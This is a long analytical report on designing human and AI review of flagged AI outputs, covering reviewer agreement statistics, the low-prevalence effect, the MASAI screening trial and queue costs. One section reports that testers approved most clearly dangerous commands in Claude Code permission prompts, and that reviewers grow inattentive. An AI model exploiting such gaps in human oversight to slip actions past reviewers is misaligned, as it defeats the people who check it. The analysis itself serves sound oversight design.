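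½ − ½ × √[(2*q*₁₂ − 1)(2*q*₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2*q*₂₃ − 1)]

If workers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, we can calculate that their error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, respectively, without knowing the correct answer to any item.

But the formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. In the example where every reviewer misjudges the same 10% of outputs, each pair agrees on about 82% of outputs, and the formula estimates each reviewer's error rate at 9.9%, about half the true 20%. Joglekar and colleagues acknowledge that workers' errors are correlated because some tasks are harder than others, but they found their method still useful on real crowd data. They expected the correlation to be small, which an operator can't assume.

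### Dawid and Skene's method

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each reviewer's error rates and the true labels together. It needs several verdicts on each output, but no known answers. A common version works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each output as its provisional label.
2. Compare each reviewer's verdicts with those labels to estimate the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, and count the provisional violations to estimate how common violations are.
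3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each output is a violation. Reviewers who seem more accurate now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the method has estimated that half the outputs are violations, that Ana's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and that Ben's and Carl's are all 60%. Ana calls an output a violation and the other two call it harmless. Ana's verdict multiplies the odds of a violation by 9 (0.9 / 0.1), and each of the others multiplies them by two-thirds (0.4 / 0.6). The odds are therefore 4 to 1, so the output has an 80% probability of being a violation even though the majority called it harmless. If only 8.3% of outputs were violations, as in the running example's queue, the same verdicts would give a probability of about 26%.

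The method can produce a wrong answer. According to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), it finds a locally optimal solution, so a different starting point could lead to a better one. *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) states that the method also assumes a reviewer's chance of error is the same for every item of a given class. A reviewer who catches all the obvious scams and none of the coded chemistry questions breaks this assumption. If all the reviewers miss the coded questions, their agreement raises the method's estimate of their accuracy.

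Later versions relax the assumption. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) adds an estimate of how hard each item is, and notes that the "crowd" in such models could be oncologists or lawyers. In *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (2022), Nguyen, Shi and colleagues at Meta let each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity vary with a classifier's score. They tested their model, Theodon, on film reviews that crowd workers had labelled positive or negative. With three labels per review, Theodon scored 0.965 on a measure of how well it ranked positive reviews above negative ones, where 1 is perfect. The original kind of model scored 0.928 and majority vote 0.893. Even with nine labels, majority vote reached only 0.915, partly because a yes-or-no result ranks reviews only coarsely.

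### Reviewers who work together

The mistakes of crowd workers who have never met are probably closer to independent than those of a dozen specialists in one office. Shared training and guidelines remove many random mistakes, so each specialist may be more accurate, but the remaining mistakes are more likely to be the same. If the trainer wrongly taught everyone that a certain kind of chemistry question is homework, a third reviewer will make the same mistake as the first two.

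Seeing the classifier's score makes this worse. A reviewer who sees 95% next to an output may lean towards upholding the flag, and if the operator then combines the score with the verdict, it counts the same evidence twice. Hiding the score doesn't fully solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues examined the most active worker in the film data, who could not have seen the scores because the researchers trained the classifiers later. This worker's sensitivity rose with the score and specificity fell, so the worker tended to miss the positive reviews that the classifier also scored low.

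Seeing a colleague's verdict has a similar effect. An independent second reviewer with 95% specificity would overturn 95 of 100 wrongful bans, but one who defers to the first reviewer half the time would overturn about 47.

An operator can keep reviewers' judgements independent with little extra work. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot had produced it. They rotated the clinicians among conversations and checked agreement after every 30.

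### How often trained reviewers agree

Raw agreement is hard to interpret when violations are uncommon, because two people who nearly always answer "harmless" will nearly always agree. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what two people would reach by guessing at their usual rates.

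In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two people judged whether AI agents had broken a policy in 30 test runs. They agreed on 27, or 90%, but kappa was only 0.52 because they would have agreed on about 79% by chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), three pairs of annotators judged whether chatbot responses broke specific rules. They agreed on a similar share, 88.9% of 90 responses, but kappa was 0.76 because they would have agreed on only about 54% by chance.

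If two reviewers in the running example err independently, they would agree on 89% of flagged outputs and have a kappa of about 0.43. The same two reviewers would have a higher kappa on a queue with more violations, so an operator should not set one kappa target for every queue.

Clinicians judging mental health conversations have shown very different levels of agreement. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Agreement was higher among Bentley and colleagues' three clinicians, at 0.77 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. All three gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases, and they split two to one in nearly all the others.

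Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found far less agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight factors, using five-point scales and shared instructions. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and on one factor they agreed less than they would have by chance.

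The rating forms probably explain part of the difference. Bentley and colleagues broke the judgement into 30 defined items, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about safety. The psychiatrists gave broader ratings, which left more room for their own views of good care. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians also all worked for the company that ran the study and had trained and calibrated together, which could raise agreement without making their ratings more accurate.

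### Mistakes and unclear rules

A second reviewer can correct a mistake but can't settle what the policy means. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes both problems. One of its two annotators misjudged texts that used an obscure sexual term they didn't know, an error that explaining the term would fix. The annotators also disagreed about statements such as telling someone to go back to a certain region, which may be harassment depending on the context. They agreed to label these cases harmless, in effect creating a new rule.

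The psychiatrists' disagreement was mostly of this second kind. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the patient engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Each applied their view consistently, and their average ratings on the same responses differed by up to 1.69 points. Jafari and colleagues argue that adding more raters wouldn't resolve the disagreement. A larger panel could show how common each view is among psychiatrists, but the company would still have to choose one.

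An operator can often distinguish random error from disagreement about the policy by giving the reviewer the same output again a few weeks later. If the verdict changes, the first was probably a slip or a guess. If two reviewers each repeat opposite verdicts and cite the same passage of the policy, that passage needs rewriting. Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest sends violations that keep recurring in its samples to policy experts, who sort them into unclear policy, new threats and false detections.

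### Extra votes at Pinterest

The third prediction from the crowd studies was that each extra vote reduces errors by less than the one before, provided the voters err independently. The most direct test with trained reviewers is in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026), which compared one reviewer with a majority vote of three on adult content that specialists had labelled. The majority vote's accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher, with recall 4.0 points higher and a false alarm rate 2.8 points lower. Dobi and colleagues report that a majority vote of three raised recall by 3.3 and 2.8 points in two policy areas, and cut the false alarm rate by 1.9 and 1.3 points.

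Extra votes helped, but apparently less than independent votes would have. Pinterest doesn't publish the single reviewer's recall, but it reports that one language model's recall on the adult content was 22.6 points higher. Since recall can't exceed 100%, the single reviewer's was at most about 77%. At 77%, two more independent reviewers would add nearly 10 points, more than the actual gain of 4. The gain would fit the simple model above if every reviewer missed the same 18% or so of violations, in which case no panel could recognise more than 82%. Independent votes would add as little as 4 points only if a single reviewer caught 58% of violations or fewer, which seems low for trained staff on adult content.

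Bentley and colleagues' study suggests that extra votes can add even less with experts. Three clinicians rated each conversation, one of them a psychologist. The majority overruled the psychologist on only 7 of 450 ratings, so adding the other two clinicians changed 1.6% of the results. This doesn't show that the psychologists were right, because the study had no answer key apart from the clinicians' own judgements.

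The prediction is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but its assumption is probably wrong. An operator that used the 89.6% figure for planning would expect too few misses.

### When a second or third judgement pays

*CrowdScreen* describes strategies for collecting more votes only while the answer is in doubt, and a company can do the same with its staff. Facebook's CLARA system combines reviewers' verdicts with classifier scores, using a model like Dawid and Skene's, and requests another review only when its confidence is too low. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement* that, in live use, this required up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting.

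One simple rule is to add a second reviewer whenever the first disagrees with the classifier. In the running example, that would send 89% of the queue to a second reviewer, since the first rightly dismisses most flags. It is better to base the decision on the classifier's score and how bad a miss would be.

Suppose a reviewer dismisses a flag. In the running example, a second review costs $2.50, plus about $1 for the risk that it leads to a wrongful ban. If the output is a violation, the second reviewer has an 80% chance of avoiding a $50 miss, which is worth $40. The second review is therefore worth its cost if the dismissed output still has more than about an 8.5% chance of being a violation. A dismissal cuts the odds of a violation to about a fifth, so the classifier's initial estimate must have been above about 31%. That 31% threshold falls to 4% if a miss costs $500, and to 0.4% if it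 costs $5,000.

These thresholds assume that reviewers make independent errors. If the violations the first reviewer missed are the hard ones, and the second reviewer catches only 40% of them, the 31% threshold rises to 49%.

The table below compares four fixed rules for the running example's 108,900 daily flags, with a miss again costing $50. It assumes that one in ten upheld flags leads to a ban, and that failing to ban a real violator also costs $50. It leaves out violations that the classifier clears and answers that it blocks, because these are the same under every rule.

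| Rule | Reviews | Missed by reviewers | Wrongful bans | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | $272,300 | $90,000 | $99,900 | $462,200 |
| Two for every flag, and a third if they disagree | $575,400 | $46,800 | $14,500 | $636,700 |
| A second for every upheld flag, and a third if they disagree | $318,200 | $104,400 | $9,700 | $432,300 |
| A second only before a ban | $275,300 | $97,200 | $5,000 | $377,500 |

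One judgement is enough for most flags at these prices. A second judgement before a ban is by far the best use of extra time, because it adds only about 1,220 reviews a day and can prevent 475 of the 500 wrongful bans. It would still be worthwhile if the second reviewer repeated most of the first reviewer's mistakes and prevented only 52 wrongful bans.

Three judgements are worthwhile when both kinds of mistake are expensive. If every upheld flag led to a ban, a majority vote of three would be the cheapest of these rules when a miss costs between about $260 and $3,000. If a miss costs more than that, it would be better to have a second reviewer read whatever the first dismisses, and let either of them uphold the flag.

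The extra opinion could also come from a language model. In *EUDAIMONIA*, a model agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. In *Holding Agents Accountable*, however, a committee of three models (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) matched the human verdict on 24 of 30 runs but found only one of the five violations. A model may also miss the same violations as the classifier, so an operator should test it on violations that the first reviewers missed before relying on it.

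### Hidden test items

Agreement between reviewers can't reveal a mistake they all make. To find one, the operator needs outputs with known answers, which it can add to the queue without telling the reviewers. Tian and colleagues use such a set, labelled by specialists, to distinguish two problems. If reviewers disagree with each other, the policy is unclear or the training hasn't worked. If they agree but differ from the specialists, they have probably all misunderstood the same part of the policy and need retraining on it.

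The most informative figure is the number of test violations that every reviewer misses. Suppose three reviewers each judge the same 100 hidden violations and each misses 20. If their errors are independent, all three should miss the same violation only about once (100 × 0.2³ = 0.8). If 10% of the violations are too hard for any reviewer to catch, all three will miss about ten. The 300 judgements would cost $750, not counting the specialists' time to prepare the answers, and would show whether a third reviewer is worth hiring.

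Judging one reviewer takes more test items than operators might expect. Joglekar and colleagues compare a worker who gets one of three items wrong with one who gets ten of 30 wrong. Both have an estimated error rate of one in three, but the first may just have been unlucky. They also warn that workers share the answers to test items, so a set used for too long will make everyone's error rate look too low. A small team in one office would presumably learn the answers even faster.

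Pinterest regularly adds items unlike those already in its test set, to cover more kinds of content. This matters because a test set can reveal a shared blind spot only if it contains the kind of violation being missed and the specialists who labelled it don't miss it too. Violations written to look harmless are the least likely to be in the set.

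## Using expert staff instead of crowd workers

In the crowd studies, experts decide the items that the crowd can't, and the 2018 Trento paper assumes that the experts are always right. A company that employs trained reviewers pays far more per judgement than a crowd marketplace charges, and should get fewer mistakes. Its reviewers will still make some, though, and the company may have nobody more expert to catch the mistakes its best specialists make.

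How much expertise helps depends on the task. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals whether white blood cells in images were blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The novices were right 67.7% of the time and the professionals 79.7%. A later experiment found that novices' errors on this task aren't independent. If they were, a majority vote of five novices would be right about 80.5% of the time, roughly matching one professional. The five novices would also be cheaper at the prices in the Trento simulations, where an expert judgement cost as much as 20 votes.

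The answer key was also not fully reliable. Three pathologists labelled the 748 images, and all three agreed on only 547 of them.

*Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compares people with moderation experience, who are not necessarily experts, to the general population as judges of toxic content. The results for women differed slightly between the two groups, by 1.8 points when one reviewer decided and by 2.3 points when a majority of 20 did, so adding reviewers did not remove the difference.

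### What people and models cost

A five-minute review costs $2.50 in the running example. Social media moderators work much faster. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a report that they process 600 to 800 items a day, or 75 to 100 an hour. At $30 an hour, that is 30 to 40 cents an item. A moderator can judge a short post in 40 seconds, but probably not weeks of conversations from a suspicious account.

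*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compares professional reviewers with language models on 1,500 social media videos. Its authors work for Zefr, which helps advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable videos. Of the 1,500 videos, 823 were positive, meaning they showed things like drugs or military conflict, or were children's content.

| | Precision | Recall | Cost for 1,500 videos |
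|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 98% | 97% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | $419 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 85% | $25 |

The reviewers cost 65 cents a video and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 4 cents. Flash found as many of the positive videos as the reviewers did, but the figures imply that it also flagged about 23% of the harmless videos, compared with 2% to 3% for the reviewers.

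The comparison probably favors the reviewers. They produced the labels themselves, and a senior colleague checked only a sample, so any mistake outside that sample counted as correct. The models are also old, and current ones would do better.

If the reviewers had checked only the roughly 960 videos that Flash flagged, the total cost would have been about $680, a price ratio of 0.70, and recall would have been about 95% if the errors were unrelated. The saving is modest because more than half of the videos were positive. It would be much larger if violations were rare.

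Language models, like any classifier, are less precise when violations are rare. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests models on two sets of posts from the social network Bluesky, one that had been through moderation and one random. The published rates imply that about 83% of the moderated posts and 2.4% of the random posts were violations. Llama 4, a general-purpose model, had a precision of 87% on the moderated posts and 30% on the random ones, and its recall fell from 96% to 83%. Under the same policy, the precision of Llama Guard, a model built for safety screening, fell from 92% to 16%. Llama 4 wrongly flagged about 4.8% of the harmless random posts, which would mean 480,000 false alarms a day for the imaginary operator.

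Speed is harder to compare. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) discusses a test on 150,000 Reddit comments in which small fine-tuned models beat larger general models by 11.5% in accuracy and 25.7% in recall. The test results don't include how long a decision took, so an operator that wants to block answers while a user waits would have to measure this itself.

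### Radiologists and AI in the MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on experts working with a classifier comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a process in which an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

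*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. Examinations therefore needed about 1.1 readings on average instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The measured cut in the trial was 44%.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same women.

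| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. They are the trial's closest measure of missed cancers, although some may have grown after the screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the AI process was not more than 20% worse, and it did.

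The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but overdiagnosis could explain some of it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers, so it would also rise if the AI process found cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial didn't measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

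Other studies mostly found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which AI support raised detection by 13.8%. In another trial, replacing one of two radiologists with AI found about 4% more cancers. AI alone found about 2% fewer than two radiologists, a difference within the margin of error. The review includes an average across the three trials, with a warning not to use it because the trials addressed different questions.

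MASAI shows that experts can halve their reading without finding fewer cancers, in a setting where under 1% of cases are positive. But a radiologist still read every examination. The AI only selected which ones got a second reading, so even a perfect risk score couldn't have cut the readings by more than half. The imaginary operator has to clear more than 98% of its outputs without any reader. The result for AI alone is closer to that situation, but it comes from a field where the positive cases aren't deliberately made to look harmless.

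The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the examinations from the effect of marking the images. A company that copied only the sorting might get a smaller benefit.

### Why experts miss rare things

Even with two readers, the Swedish programme missed about a quarter of the cancers. One likely reason is that cancer is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known laboratory experiment in which people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in 50% of the images, but 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%.

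Radiologists do something similar at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, gave fictitious patient names to 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, and added them to a hospital's normal workflow over nine months. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. The planted cases raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one sitting.

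The six radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in that session, compared with 30% of the same cancers in the normal workflow. All six later found the same seven of the 15 cancers that a colleague had missed, so those seven were not too faint to see. The false alarm rate rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the session, though this difference could be due to chance.

The two conditions differed in more than how rare cancers were. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which seems right. Still, 15 missed cancers is a small number, and in the clinic only one radiologist read each case.

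Psychologists describe such results with two numbers. *Discrimination* is how well a person can tell positives from negatives, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the person wants before calling something positive:

Discrimination = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate)

Criterion = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a distance on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. By these formulas, the radiologists' criterion was 0.44 higher when cancer was rare. Suppose the imaginary operator measured its reviewers' 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity on a practice set where half the items were violations. If the reviewers' criterion rose by the same 0.44 on the real queue, their sensitivity would fall to about 66% and their specificity would rise to about 98%. They would catch about 5,900 of the 9,000 flagged violations a day instead of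 7,200.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had a large effect on the criterion (how much evidence people needed before reporting a target) and no clear effect on discrimination (how well they told targets from non-targets). Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the experiments used target rates of 2% to 5%, so they provide little evidence about a stream with one violation in 1,000.

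Lyu and colleagues found that when blasts fell from 50% to 20% of the images, both professionals and novices became more reluctant to report one, but the professionals' criterion moved less. Neither group's criterion moved significantly unless people learned after each image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern across studies. Immediate feedback seems to make the effect larger, probably because it keeps confirming that "no" is the right answer.

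It is unclear how much of this applies to reading conversations. People who judge vaguer categories without feedback can shift in the opposite direction. In experiments that Lyu and colleagues cite, people began to call more borderline research proposals unethical when unethical proposals became rare. A reviewer applying a vague policy without feedback might become harsher as violations get rarer, while one looking for a clear-cut violation might start to miss it. The operator can only tell which is happening by testing its own reviewers on items whose correct labels are known.

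Making reviewers spend longer on each output might not help. *No stone unturned* reports two experiments in which people rotated virtual cubes to look for a letter on one side. They missed a larger share of the letters when letters were rare, even though they searched for just as long.

### When extra votes make it worse

When the items reviewers are looking for are rare, all reviewers become more likely to miss them, which makes majority voting less effective. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed students' answers on the blood cell task. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. Voting helped in the conditions where students were usually right.

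Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a crowdsourcing platform for medical images. People received feedback on whether they had been right for a third of the images. Of the other images, 20% showed blasts. When 20% of the feedback images also showed blasts, the combined yes-or-no votes of nine people missed 28% of the blasts. When half of the feedback images showed blasts, people missed fewer blasts in the other images but raised more false alarms.

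This fits the finding that feedback makes the effect larger, since people seem to learn how common positives are from the items that come with answers. A company that already hides test items in its queue could make half of those test items violations and tell reviewers the answers afterwards. This is worth testing before a company relies on it, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that much earlier research found the effect hard to reduce.

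A different remedy worked better on DiagnosUs, where some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues corrected each person's probabilities using the images with known answers, averaged nine of the corrected probabilities, and corrected the average again. Each correction multiplied the log-odds by one constant and added another, much like the repairs for classifier scores. When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, this method cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms of only about 3%. Without the second correction, the average still missed more than half of the blasts.

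### How sorting helps the reviewer

A classifier makes violations more common in what people read. In the running example, violations are 0.1% of all outputs but 8.3% of the flagged ones, or 47% with the better classifier. The better classifier therefore gives reviewers less to read and may also help them recognise more of the violations. As a rough upper limit, if reviewers' sensitivity rose from 70% to 88%, as it did for the radiologists, they would catch 7,920 of the 9,000 flagged violations instead of 6,300, without extra training.

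Hospitals already divide screening between machines and expert staff. Lyu and colleagues describe large laboratories where an automated analyser screens blood samples first, a technologist then sees a selection with more abnormal cells, and a pathologist sees one with even more. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes a similar step for content moderation, in which a language model removes harmless items from queues that contain few violations.

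A higher share of real cases in the queue may help only if reviewers know about it. When Lyu and colleagues' participants moved from a block with feedback and few blasts to one with many blasts and no feedback, they stayed as cautious as before. The professionals were cautious from the start, perhaps out of habit from their jobs. An operator that installs a better classifier should probably tell its reviewers that about half of the queue is now real.

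### The testers who approved dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most discouraging result about human review. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead whether the command may run. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The classifier judged the same commands.

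| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. A moderator who handles 75 to 100 items an hour reaches the fiftieth within 40 minutes.

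The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. Letting either the tester or the classifier block a command would have stopped 89.6% of commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Blocking a command only when both agreed would have stopped just 13%. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed tended to be harder for the testers to catch too.

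However, these people were trying to finish a programming task that the prompts interrupted, not working as policy reviewers. The code wasn't their own, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The prompts were also unsorted, so each tester saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Trained radiologists also do worse when what they are looking for is rare. A reviewer whose whole job is to judge a sorted queue should do far better than 13.6%.

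Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study while making auto mode the default. The study does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Anthropic's data from real use also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

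Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems. In August it still recommended that users check risky changes to live systems themselves.

The testers' result shows what happens to the routing rule when reviewers stop paying attention. In real use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. If nearly all of those prompts are harmless, specificity is about 97%. With a sensitivity of 13.6% and the earlier prices of $500 for a miss, $20 for a false alarm and $5 for a review, an output with probability *p* of being a violation costs:

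Review = 5 + *p* × 0.864 × 500 + (1 − *p*) × 0.03 × 20 = 5.60 + 431.4*p*

Review is cheaper than clearing only when *p* is above 8.2%, and cheaper than blocking only when *p* is below 3.2%. No output meets both conditions, so human review is never the cheapest choice. At these prices, a reviewer with 97% specificity needs a sensitivity of at least 29% for any output to be worth sending to them. A quick glance that cost less than about $2 could still be worthwhile for a few outputs.

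The table below applies the same rule to other groups' error rates. These rates come from very different tasks, so the bands show only how much the choice of reviewer matters.

| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video reviewers (Levi and colleagues) | 97% | about 98% | 1.1% to 42% |
| AI-supported screening (Gommers and colleagues) | 80.5% | 98.5% | 1.3% to 12.5% |
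| Radiologists, cancer common (Evans and colleagues) | 88% | 73% | 2.3% to 12.9% |
| Radiologists, cancer rare (Evans and colleagues) | 70% | 80% | 2.5% to 6.6% |
| Testers approving commands (Anthropic) | 13.6% | 97%, assumed | none |

When cancer is rare, the band for the same radiologists reading the same images is less than half as wide. An operator that measures its reviewers on a practice set full of violations will therefore send them outputs it should block.

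### Following the machine

Reviewers usually know the classifier's verdict, and this can make them less accurate when it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

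A machine that fails to flag something can also mislead people. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Both experiments were small and contained far more machine errors than a system in routine use would make. In MASAI, where the AI was usually right, readers who saw its marks did better overall.

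Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Wrong advice reduces doctors' accuracy by a similar amount when they think it comes from a human expert. This is another reason to hide a colleague's verdict from a second reviewer.

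Reviewers would soon learn to distrust a flag that is usually wrong. Showing them the classifier's score is probably more dangerous than showing them the flag. In the earlier fraud example, the review band ran from about 1.5% to 12%. A reviewer who sees "4%" could reasonably take it as a reason to dismiss the output, even though the operator sent it for review because 4% is too high to ignore.

As an easy precaution, an operator could have the reviewer record a verdict before the classifier's score appears, and keep both answers. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites research in which people relied too heavily on a computer's marks, especially when they saw the marks from the start rather than after making a first decision.

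Long reliance on a classifier might also weaken reviewers' own skill. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients could explain some of the drop.

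### When there is nobody better to ask

The fourth prediction from the crowd studies was that hard items should go early to a better reviewer. MASAI supports sending them early, because the examinations with the highest risk scores went to two radiologists from the start. But the second radiologist was a peer of the first rather than a more expert reader, and a high risk score is not the same as difficulty. For example, a subtle cancer that the AI scored 3 got only one reader, just as a healthy case would.

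Whether a specialist review is worth paying for depends on how much a missed violation costs. Suppose a specialist costs $100 an hour and recognises 90% of violations, while an ordinary reviewer costs $30 an hour and recognises 80%. A five-minute review by the specialist costs $5.83 more. If a miss costs $50, the extra sensitivity saves at most $5, so it never justifies sending the case straight to the specialist. If a miss costs $500, it does so when the output has more than about a 12% chance of being a violation. At $5,000 a miss, the threshold falls to about 1.2%. The prediction therefore holds for the worst violations but not for minor ones, even when they are hard to judge.

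A model may judge the hardest cases better than a human reviewer. Levi and colleagues describe a video about a fictional serial killer that every model classified correctly but the human reviewer got wrong, until a senior colleague corrected the error. Letting the model decide can also work better than showing its answer to a reviewer. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. The median score was 76% for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

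In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The user may be worse at noticing danger, but asking them is still sensible because they know what they authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for its earlier post, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action.

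A review team could similarly divide hard cases by who can answer the part that is in doubt. A biologist can say whether a protocol would work, but can't tell from a single conversation what the user intends to do with the answer. A more senior reviewer reading the same transcript would be no better able to tell.

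## Setting staffing, waiting times and what reviewers may do

The crowd studies start with a fixed pool of papers, and taking a month to sort it does little harm. Their price ratio doesn't include time. An AI company gets new flags every minute, and a correct verdict is worth much less if it comes after the user has acted on the answer. The company also has to choose among several responses, from doing nothing to calling the police, whereas a crowd worker only decides whether to exclude a paper.

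### When flags arrive faster than people can read them

In the running example, the classifier flags 108,900 outputs a day. Suppose the operator has 1,042 reviewers instead of 1,134, enough for only 100,000 reviews a day. The queue then grows by 8,900 outputs a day. After 30 days, 267,000 outputs are waiting, including about 22,000 violations. If reviewers take the oldest first, a newly flagged output then waits 2.7 days for review. After a year, the wait is more than a month.

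Reading the most serious flags first keeps the wait short for those, but nobody ever reads the 8,900 least serious flags each day. An operator that can't hire more people should decide in advance whether to clear or block these automatically, so that their outcome doesn't depend on the length of the queue.

Hiring just enough people for the average day doesn't work either. Flags arrive unevenly, and an hour that a reviewer spends idle on a quiet morning can't help on a busy afternoon. For one reviewer, if flags arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the standard formula is:

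Average wait = review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of working time the reviewer spends on reviews. The denominator is the spare capacity, so halving it roughly doubles the wait. The table below also gives the wait for five specialists sharing one queue of longer cases.

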